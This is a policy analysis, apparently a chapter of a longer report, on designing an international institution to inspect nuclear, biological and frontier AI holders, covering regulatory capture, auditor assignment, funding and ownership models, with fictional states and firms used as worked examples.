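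Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, control of information in nine, and the media and the high status of technology executives in seven each. Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the more familiar worry that big companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors.

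The experts interviewed gave several examples of people moving from government to industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, who was organising forums on AI policy, moved to Microsoft. The experts disagreed about how serious a problem this was, and most did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy.

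The study is a good guide to where to look for capture, but the numbers show only how many experts worried about each channel. The sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to international institutions. No interviewee thought companies were trying to shape the structure of regulatory bodies, but hardly any AI regulators existed in early 2024.

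*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested one possible channel for capture using documents instead of interviews: 2,664 comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and consultations about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in submissions of the same length, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to capture. But comments are the most public way to influence a rule, and counting citations would not reveal whether a company had withheld its test results.

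*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats these dangers as a reason for caution about regulating AI at all. It argues that officials who know they lack expertise will seek it from the dominant companies, which have their own interests in the outcome. The risk is real for an inspectorate that has to recruit from the developers. But without regulation, the same companies would make the decisions with less scrutiny. Chesterman observes that they tend to accept the need for rules in theory but oppose each specific proposal.

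Studies in other industries have found mixed effects when officials move to private employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined firms defending companies had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. AI developers might likewise hire inspectors for their leniency or their skill. The safest rule would stop inspectors from joining a company they had recently inspected but let them work elsewhere in the industry, since a complete ban would make it very hard to recruit good inspectors.

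### The auditor in the White House accord

The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its own models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses both, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that many other industries use a similar arrangement, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

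The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore select its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies will also develop the standards together. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditors' reports go to the directors, with no mention of publication or a government recipient.

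Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties for a breach and gives no agency the job of supervising it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and might treat a broken public promise as deception. But it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls.

The companies obtained a very light arrangement in the accord, but that does not prove capture without evidence that they pushed the government away from a stricter one. The accord also acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new federal task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by around the beginning of February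 2027.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules about who is qualified to provide it, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests she is right to ask. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.

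These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. Smoke is easier to measure than a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, and two honest AI evaluators might well disagree about that ability. Repeating some of the tests would expose careless or dishonest work more reliably than an error that all evaluators make.

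The institution should therefore assign evaluators to developers and pay them from the AI levy. If it only approved a list, each developer could pick the most lenient evaluator on it. So few evaluators are qualified that the draw may sometimes have only two or three candidates, and developers would have to explain their systems to a new team every few years.

### Companies inside state delegations

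Company employees can cast the votes even in an institution where only states have a vote. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that makes rules for shipping, governments choose their own delegates. InfluenceMap, a British research group, found in 2017 that 31 percent of the countries at a recent meeting of the environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. Each country's dues depend mainly on the tonnage of ships registered there, so a few countries with large registries pay much of the budget.

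The Marshall Islands has one of the largest ship registries, which a private company in Virginia runs. The company's employees also represented the country at the IMO. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that they were reluctant to give up the country's seat when its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, came in person in 2015 to argue for limits on shipping emissions.

Defenders of the practice reply that shipping rules are technical and small governments cannot afford their own experts. A government can also overrule its delegates if it cares enough. The Marshall Islands did so and in 2021 joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a $100-per-tonne charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, one of the most ambitious plans before the IMO.

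Companies may well have slowed the IMO for decades, but a government caused its most visible retreat, in 2025. That April, members approved a plan to charge ships for emissions above certain limits, with the support of the International Chamber of Shipping, the main industry association. In October, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the plan's adoption for a year, after the United States had threatened its supporters with visa restrictions and port fees.

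The International Seabed Authority controls mining of the seabed beyond national waters. A mining company needs a state to sponsor it, and some of these states are tiny. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. In 2019 the firm's chief executive, Gerard Barron, addressed the authority's council from Nauru's seat. Two years later Nauru used a treaty clause that gave the authority two years to finish its mining rules.

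The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the authority's staff had given the company information about valuable areas that the treaty reserved for developing countries. Michael Lodge, the secretary-general, denied that they had done anything improper. Critics also object to the authority's technical commission, which reviews applications largely in private and has included people who worked for contractors. If the commission recommends a project, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its chambers.

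But the contractors have not obtained what they most wanted. The two-year deadline passed in July 2023 without mining rules, and by the end of 2025 the authority had not approved any commercial mining. In 2024 its members replaced Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer. In April 2025 The Metals Company applied for permission to mine from the United States, which has never joined the treaty. The company probably would not have needed to bypass the authority if it had thoroughly captured it.

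A combined institution would attract the same arrangement. If Velland joined, it might send Tessaly's lawyers to the board because it had no AI experts of its own. The institution should require delegates to declare who pays them and allow only government employees to vote. It would then have to pay for independent advice for small countries, which might otherwise lose their only expertise.

### Governments that use companies

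A state can also use a company for its own purposes. From 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. The services rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Journalists revealed the full story in 2020. Customers had trusted the company partly because it was private and based in a neutral country.

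Governments can make such demands without secretly owning a company. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that an American agency may punish a supplier for setting conditions. Governments can legitimately direct companies in many ways, but it becomes a problem when a government makes a company mislead the institution.

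Suppose Norvania's defence ministry orders Tessaly to hide a model that can break into foreign power grids. Rules on lobbying and staff movement would not help, because the ministry, rather than Tessaly, is trying to avoid inspection. Inspectors could compare Tessaly's declarations with chip sales and data-centre records. Employees could report the project confidentially to the institution, though many would rightly worry about prosecution at home.

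Norvania could reasonably ask to protect some military secrets. The treaty might let a government withhold details if it tells the board that a restricted project exists and roughly how much compute it uses. A government determined to cheat would not declare its project, but if inspectors later found it, the government would have a harder time explaining the omission as a misunderstanding.

### Whether combination dilutes capture

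One argument for overseeing the three hazards through a single institution is that no one industry could dominate it. Jonathan Macey, a law professor, argued in 1992 that an agency responsible for one industry is easier to capture than one responsible for several. A combined institution would hear from energy, health and defence ministries as well as AI developers. In the earlier mixed-budget example, the AI levy would provide 30 percent of the institution's income, but it might provide all the income of a separate AI body.

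Dilution works best when the industries are rivals. A railway will complain if a regulator favours trucks, but a nuclear power company gains nothing from strict AI inspections and may not notice lenient ones. Even rivalry may not be enough. The Interstate Commerce Commission began regulating trucking as well as railways in 1935, and in 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that it still favoured the railways over their competitors.

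Pressure from other groups may not serve the public interest either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies whose positions AI threatens. This pressure would weaken the developers' influence, but it might lead to rules that protect existing jobs and do little about dangerous models.

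The opposite worry is that combination would let the richest holder influence the work on all three hazards. Suppose the bigger AI host is angry about an inspection of one of its developers. In the earlier example, it could order its companies to withhold €54 million from a separate AI institution. If the institutions were combined, it could also withhold the €52.5 million it owes for nuclear and biological work. It could stop paying all three institutions even if they were separate, but it would have to start two more disputes unrelated to its complaint.

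A combined institution also makes it easier to trade votes. Suppose two AI hosts want to exempt some models, six other countries want fewer visits to their enrichment plants, and four more want to keep their biodefence laboratories off the list. On three separate 35-seat boards, none of these groups could block a two-thirds decision alone. On a single board of the same size, they together have the 12 votes needed to block one and can protect one another's exemptions.

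The claim about dilution is therefore partly right. Combining the three fields in one institution would probably make it less dependent on AI companies but give those companies' home governments more to bargain with. Separate accounts for the three hazards would reduce that danger, since money withheld over AI could not close a nuclear programme. But they would also stop the director from quickly moving spare money to a pandemic response.

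### What the safeguards would cost

Most safeguards cost little compared with a €300 million budget. Suppose four of the 20 biology and AI inspectors leave each year, and the institution pays each of them €150,000 to wait a year before joining a company they inspected. That would cost €600,000, or 0.2 percent of the budget. Repeating a tenth of the 440 inspection days at AI developers would cost about €528,000 at the nuclear rate of €12,000 a day. The larger drawbacks are delay, lost expertise and arguments with members.

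| Channel | Safeguard | Main cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld dues | Separate accounts and a reserve | Less money available for emergencies | A large payer delays after an unwelcome report |
| Control of appointments | One fixed term; dismissal only for proven misconduct, with an appeal | A weak leader is hard to remove | Members demand a resignation without publishing the charges |
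| Traded board votes | Separate, published votes on each hazard | Longer meetings and less room for compromise | The same countries always support one another's exemptions |
| Promotion alongside policing | Separate managers, staff and budgets | Some duplicated expertise | Critical findings wait until an aid project ends |
| Review by peers or funders | An independent office chooses which experiments need review | Slower approval of research | A funder refers almost no projects |
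| Control of information | A legal right to data, with some tests repeated | About €528,000 a year for AI | Inspectors' reports repeat the company's figures |
| Staff movement | A paid one-year ban on joining a company recently inspected | About €600,000 a year | Inspectors join companies soon after praising them |
| Lobbying and drafting | A public record of meetings and proposed wording | Less frank conversations | Company wording reaches the final rule unchanged |
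| Auditors chosen by the company | Random assignment and payment from a common fund | New teams have much to learn | One auditor gets most of the work and finds few faults |
| Company employees as delegates | Declared employers; only officials vote | Paid advisers for small countries | Delegates cannot explain who instructed them |
| Government pressure on companies | Independent records and protection for informants | Disputes over military secrets | A developer discloses less after a defence contract |

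The AI Accountability Lab, which has mapped the industry's influence on policy, also wants binding rules on contacts between governments and companies. Its paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on experience with tobacco, drug and oil companies. Inspectors have to talk to AI developers to understand their models, so the total separation that some health campaigners seek from the tobacco industry would not work for AI. Inspectors can still keep minutes and publish them after removing trade secrets.

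None of the warning signs proves capture. An auditor might find few faults because a company is well run, and a funder might refer few projects because it supports few dangerous ones. A small evaluation office outside the inspectorate should investigate such signs and publish what it finds. Its head should report to the full membership rather than the board, where the countries with the most to hide are likely to have seats.

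## Fitting the choices into one institution

The best answers to the four decisions differ by hazard. For example, national dues suit nuclear inspections, while a levy on sales suits AI. A designer could apply the same rules to everyone anyway, or let separate bodies cooperate instead of building a single institution. The designer could also change who holds the dangerous capability by putting it under public or international ownership.

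### Four complete designs

A *single statute* would apply the same rules to a reactor, a virus laboratory and an AI developer. Wilson's treaty comes closest to this, and uniform rules would leave fewer of the gaps he feared as technologies merge. They would also make it harder to argue for special treatment, because an exemption for Tessaly would apply to laboratories and power stations too.

An institution with *separate councils* would have one director and one general conference, but a different council, inspectorate and budget for each hazard. One staff can apply different rules to different holders, as the European Commission has done. From 1967 a single Commission applied three treaties, on coal and steel (until 2002), nuclear energy and the general economy. It collected a levy directly from coal and steel companies, while governments at first paid for most of its other work. It also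 sent inspectors to nuclear plants under the nuclear treaty, and still does.

All three European treaties had the same six members, but a combined institution could not expect its parts to have identical membership. The World Bank Group handles uneven membership by requiring a country to belong to its main bank, which lends to governments, before it can join the International Finance Corporation. The corporation invests in private companies and keeps its funds separate.

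Under *shared services*, the nuclear, biological and AI bodies would stay independent but might jointly run a training school for inspectors, a secure computer network or a register of accidents. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick make the best case for this approach, at least within AI, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Three founders of OpenAI proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in spring 2023, but less than a year later Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others.

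Proponents of dividing the work among several bodies give three reasons. The bodies can work on different problems at once, each can choose the members it needs, and some can start without a treaty. The UN already runs its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a similar way. The Dialogue's joint secretariat consists of the Secretary-General's office, the UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO (United Nations, 2026).

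The fourth design is *changed ownership*. Governments would take over the dangerous capability, separately or together, and run it themselves or through contractors.

| Decision | Single statute | Separate councils | Shared services | Changed ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All states, on equal terms | All states in one conference; each council reserves seats for states that host its hazard | Each body picks its own; a state can join one and refuse another | States as joint owners; companies as partners or contractors |
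| Inspection | The same visits for every site above a danger threshold | Nuclear material, risky experiments and AI developers, with different rules for each | Also different for each hazard, but every body must negotiate its own access | Mostly a search for unauthorised projects |
| Payment | One scale of fees for every site | National dues for nuclear and biological work and a levy for AI, in separate accounts | Each body raises its own money and pays a share of common costs | The owners provide the capital |
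| Capture | One set of safeguards, which the richest holder can try to weaken for everyone | Separate votes, but one director to put pressure on | Pressure on one body spreads less easily, but small bodies have few experts | The owners judge their own facilities |

### What centralisation would change

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp found that a central body for governing AI would have more political power, avoid duplicated work and make it easier for poor countries to take part, since they could send diplomats to one set of meetings instead of six. It would also give governments less opportunity to shop around for the forum they liked best.

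But they warned that big institutions are slow and hard to repair. They gave the example of trade talks, in which 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent, while 125 parties in a later round took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. A central body may also have to choose between weak rules that nearly everyone accepts and strict rules that few accept. They concluded that a well-designed central body could work for a coherent set of issues, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having several bodies.

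Nuclear, biological and AI hazards are a much less coherent set than the AI issues that Cihon and his colleagues considered. Different countries also have to agree in each field. An AI agreement mainly needs the United States and China, plus a few countries that make chips and the machines used to produce them. A biological agreement needs most of the 27 countries on the 2023 list of level-4 laboratories. If one treaty covers all three hazards and takes effect only when every important host has ratified it, the most reluctant host can delay the whole treaty.

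A designer can avoid this by letting each part of the treaty take effect separately. If the bigger AI host accepted the biological part in 2029 and refused the AI part, visits to laboratories could begin while the argument over AI continued. But governments would then be tempted to join only the parts that subject other countries to inspection. The treaty could require any state with more than, say, 5 percent of the world's capacity in one field to join that part before it voted in the others. This rule would keep some governments out of the treaty entirely, so it would need a grace period of several years.

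Klein and Patrick acknowledge that when bodies overlap and no one is in charge, some work gets done twice and some not at all, and rivals such as the United States and China can set up competing forums. They suggest that countries agree on common principles from the start, and they approve of Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI summit.

The gaps matter most when two organizations each hold part of a dangerous capability. For example, Tessaly's model might suggest changes that would make influenza spread more easily, but only a laboratory like Karsholm could make the virus. An AI body could test the model but would have no right to ask how Karsholm was using the suggestions, while a biological body could visit Karsholm but could not examine the model. If both bodies had promised confidentiality, neither could tell the other what it had found. A combined institution could send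 a joint team to both Tessaly and Karsholm.

That is the best argument for combining AI with biology. It is a weaker argument for including nuclear safeguards, because someone with a model's advice would still need enriched uranium. Two independent bodies could also solve the problem if they had already signed an agreement to share confidential findings and send joint teams.

### Changing the owner

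In March 1946, only months after the first atomic bombs, American officials published a plan for international ownership of nuclear technology. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible. The committee's consultants, led by the public-power administrator David Lilienthal, wrote most of the plan, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the science.

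The consultants started from who held the technology. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to find out what each country intended, because the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Any mine or plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

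They also thought an agency that only policed would attract poor scientists and fall behind. An authority that did its own research would know what to look for. It would spread its plants among countries, so that if a government seized the plants on its territory, it would gain no decisive lead and other countries would have time to respond.

In June, Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators and said no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten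 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The two sides disagreed about many things, but the order of steps alone might have made the plan fail. The only country with bombs wanted to keep them until it could trust the others, while the others had to stop their own work and hope it would give them up. Any plan to transfer ownership of AI would meet the same difficulty.

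Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a transfer in 2023, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only one highly secure organisation, supported by its member states, would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits, while companies could continue to build narrower systems. The proposal would remove the commercial race, which no inspectorate can do. It would also end the problem of national regulators overseeing companies that know far more than they do. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

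Ownership would also do less to reveal cheating in AI than it would have under the 1946 plan. The existence of an unauthorised uranium mine would have been evidence of a violation. A large data centre could be serving a bank or an ordinary chatbot, so inspectors would still have to check what it was running. Hausenloy's consortium would therefore need much of the same inspectorate as any other design, in addition to its laboratory.

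Buying out the present holders would be expensive. If Tessaly's shareholders wanted ten times the company's annual turnover, they would ask for $200 billion, several hundred times the combined institution's yearly budget. Governments could seize the company for less, but its engineers could leave. A single project would also attract spies, and a theft or accident there could affect everyone. No rival developer would exist to point out its mistakes.

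Belfield suggested a narrower project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily protected sites. He thought it could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by big technology companies or by one country. It would begin with a pilot, attract more investment if the pilot worked, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. The companies would stay involved, so governments would not have to replace the companies' staff. But to the Chinese government the sequence would look rather like Baruch's, because the United States and its allies would secure the technology first and discuss controls on it afterwards.

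Belfield paired the project with an International AI Agency that would spread access to AI and monitor compliance. A similar dual mandate caused trouble in the nuclear field. The project the agency would most need to inspect would also be led by the United States, probably one of the agency's largest funders. Belfield acknowledged that all four of his proposals would make much less sense if more efficient algorithms or training across scattered data centres removed the need for huge concentrations of chips.

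Europe already has a mild form of international ownership. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the European Community legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries. But a company that obtains the material properly has an unlimited right to use it, so this ownership has barely changed who controls the material in practice. Owning Tessaly's model on the same terms would give the institution a useful claim in court, but it would not stop Tessaly from running the model.

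### What governments and scientists are proposing now

The proposals of late 2026 concern AI alone, and most would lead to another separate body. On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international organisation to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of containment failures. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) quotes their demand that developers report such failures to the organisation, which would eventually make them public. Developers would keep these models off the internet by default until better methods existed.

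The scientists sensibly define the holder as any organisation that develops, deploys or tests a cyber-capable model, which covers ministries as well as companies. They want independent oversight, but their three recommendations don't include inspectors or funding. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compared the register to the study of air accidents. According to the news site Arab48, he said that international reporting need not mean one regulatory system for every country. Nuclear, biological and AI bodies could easily share a register of this kind.

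Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considered the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Even if LeCun is right, a register would be useful, because engineers learn from failures too. The AI Act doesn't help a country outside the EU if an escaped agent has entered its computers.

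A month earlier Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, called for governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reports that she considered an agreement between the United States and China essential, but she offered no design for an institution. If governments took her comparison literally and modelled an AI treaty on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they would confirm the advantage of the present hosts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire such weapons.

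Grossi, another candidate for the post, doubted that the IAEA was a good model. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes him as saying in a July debate that "the diffuse way in which models are developed makes that difficult". He preferred a platform on which everyone could agree on rules of behaviour. His objection applies well to open-weight models but much less to the newest closed ones, which come from fewer companies than there are countries with nuclear power stations.

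In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

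Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards a few days later. He also said the world might need an international institution to do for AI some of what the ITU and the IAEA do in their fields. He spoke of a single institution, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, though Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* interprets this as two jobs for two institutions. He wanted countries to begin with comparable tests and quick cross-border reports of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. A framework convention could set out principles first and leave the harder rules for later protocols, which would suit a designer who wanted different rules for different holders.

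The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. The second Global Dialogue follows in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Neither meeting is likely to create an inspectorate. Officials quoted in Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* said the Dialogue should complement existing initiatives rather than centralise them. Because the Dialogue covers only non-military AI, a frontier developer that came under a defence ministry might fall outside its scope.

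The United States would be the greatest obstacle to anything stronger. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. His government had already voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States considered the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach".

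Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless told the Security Council on 24 November that accountability had to reach the companies that build AI. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted countries to agree on common ways to evaluate frontier systems and to work towards a framework with independent oversight. With Washington opposed, a separate body that begins with standards and incident reports has a much better chance than a combined institution. Its founders could still leave room for a later merger, for instance by using the same confidentiality rules as the IAEA and the OPCW.

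### When the holders change

Any design governments choose will rest on a description of the holders that may soon be out of date. Four changes are plausible enough to test.

**A government nationalises its frontier developer.** If Norvania bought Tessaly, a fine would only move money from one government account to another, so under a single statute the penalties would fail first. Under separate councils, the levy would fail first, and the AI account could lose up to €54 million of its €90 million if the bigger AI host took over its developers and refused to let a foreign body tax state property. A separate AI body would probably lose its embedded evaluators, whose contracts were with the old management. An international consortium would lose its monopoly because one of its own members would be running a rival project.

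A transfer clause would fix this by moving a developer under government control to a category for state holders. In that category, the government owes the levy, and the institution's own inspectors replace the national regulator as the main check. The clause should depend on control rather than ownership. It might apply only after 90 days of control, because a brief intervention, such as the directive that kept two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, hardly justifies changing a developer's category.

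**Open-weight models give thousands of organisations today's frontier capability.** In three of the designs, the rule for choosing whom to inspect would fail first. If 5,000 organisations ran such a model, the 440 inspection days set aside for developers would allow about 42 minutes each. The single-statute design would do worst, because it would require all 5,000 to register. The changed-ownership design would instead fail because its monopoly would be no use once copies of the model were widely available.

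A better threshold would help, but only if it applied before release. Belfield explains that governments intend the usual threshold of 10^26 operations to rise over time so that it catches only a few systems. That limits the workload, but a model that can help someone attack a hospital remains dangerous after larger ones appear. Models could also escape the rule as efficiency improves. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in three years.

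The statute should therefore have a second threshold based on what a model can do. Federico Fusco, a researcher whose work Biometric Update describes, suggests that developers confidentially notify a regulator before releasing a model with serious cyber capability if harm is foreseeable. Inspection can achieve little once a dangerous model is public, so the same clause could then move money from inspecting developers to repairing vulnerable software and screening DNA orders.

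Suppose private companies open 300 new commercial reactor sites over ten years. At the nuclear average of 11 days and about €132,000 per site, inspecting them would take 3,300 more field days a year and add almost €40 million to an annual nuclear budget of €150 million. Inspectors should still be able to get into the sites, because they already know how to deal with private utilities. The first problem would be funding. Under both separate councils and shared services, national dues would fall short because they don't grow when a company builds a reactor. A single statute that charges a fee for every site would cope better.

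If an authority had to own the dangerous plants, it would be hard to decide which plants counted as dangerous. The consultants of 1946 hoped that technicians could alter reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, and that countries could safely run some reactors themselves. Experts later became more doubtful about this. An authority that had to own 300 more sites would need a great deal of money.

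Regular reviews are enough to correct the dues, since companies need years to license and build a reactor. Every five years, the board could compare private operators' share of the sites with the share of the nuclear budget they pay, and charge them a fee if the gap had grown too wide.

**Dangerous biological work concentrates in a few commercial facilities.** University groups might prefer to send risky experiments to a company with better equipment. If the 60 research groups in the earlier inspection plan all used five such companies, a rule of eight days per site would cut inspections from 480 days to 40. Under a single statute, that rule would fail first. Under separate councils or shared services, the fee exemption would fail first, because taxpayers would be paying to supervise five profitable businesses. The companies would also have more money for lobbying than professors do.

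Changed ownership would actually become easier. Five facilities are few enough for governments to buy, and they already run the two approved smallpox stores.

As a repair, a laboratory that carried out more than 5 percent of the world's listed experiments could move to a category with the same duties as a frontier developer, including a fee and auditors the institution assigns. The 480 inspection days would remain, or 96 for each of the five. Laboratories might split themselves up to stay below 5 percent, so inspectors should count sites with the same owner together.

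| Change | Single statute | Separate councils | Shared services | Changed ownership | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer nationalised | Fines | AI levy | Evaluators' contracts | Ban on rival projects | Transfer after 90 days of state control |
| Frontier capability in open-weight models | Registration of every holder | List of developers to visit | List of developers to visit | Monopoly on development | Capability threshold before release |
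| Private reactors multiply | Equal visits, if staff numbers stay fixed | National dues | National dues | List of dangerous plants | Review every five years |
| Risky biology concentrates | Equal visits per site | Exemption from fees | Exemption from fees | Nothing at first | Transfer above 5 percent of experiments |

Someone must have the power to move a holder between categories without reopening the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a shortened procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, but any member's objection sends the proposal to the full conference. Members agreed in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. A similar delay would be too long for AI, because a downloadable model can catch up with the frontier in a few months.

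A technical committee could make such changes, and they would take effect after 30 days unless the relevant council voted them down. To limit the committee's power, each change could expire after a year unless the council confirmed it. Separate councils have an advantage here. Under a single statute, countries that cared only about reactors could delay a change about AI. Under shared services, a laboratory that began combining biology and AI might have no body willing to accept it.

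### Questions to ask of a draft statute

Anyone can use these questions to check a draft. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question makes the later ones less important.

1. What could this institution do that separate bodies with a good agreement to share information could not? If it would only save money on offices and training, shared services are enough.
2. For each hazard, who can stop the dangerous work within a day, and has the state with power over that person agreed to join?
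3. Can work on one hazard begin if an important state rejects the rules on another?
4. Does the draft define holders by what they can do, or by labels such as "company" and "laboratory"? Try the definition on an army laboratory, a state-owned developer and someone who has downloaded a model.
5. When a manager refuses to admit inspectors, which government has to answer for it, and to whom?
6. How many days of inspection does the draft promise in a year, and how many inspectors does it pay for?
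7. If the largest payer stopped paying tomorrow, which inspections would end first? A draft that lets a quarrel over AI stop visits to uranium plants needs separate accounts.
8. Who chooses the director, the evaluators and the experts who write the thresholds, and who employs them afterwards?
9. If a holder changed owners or lost its monopoly next month, which rule would stop working, and who could repair it before the next meeting of the full membership?
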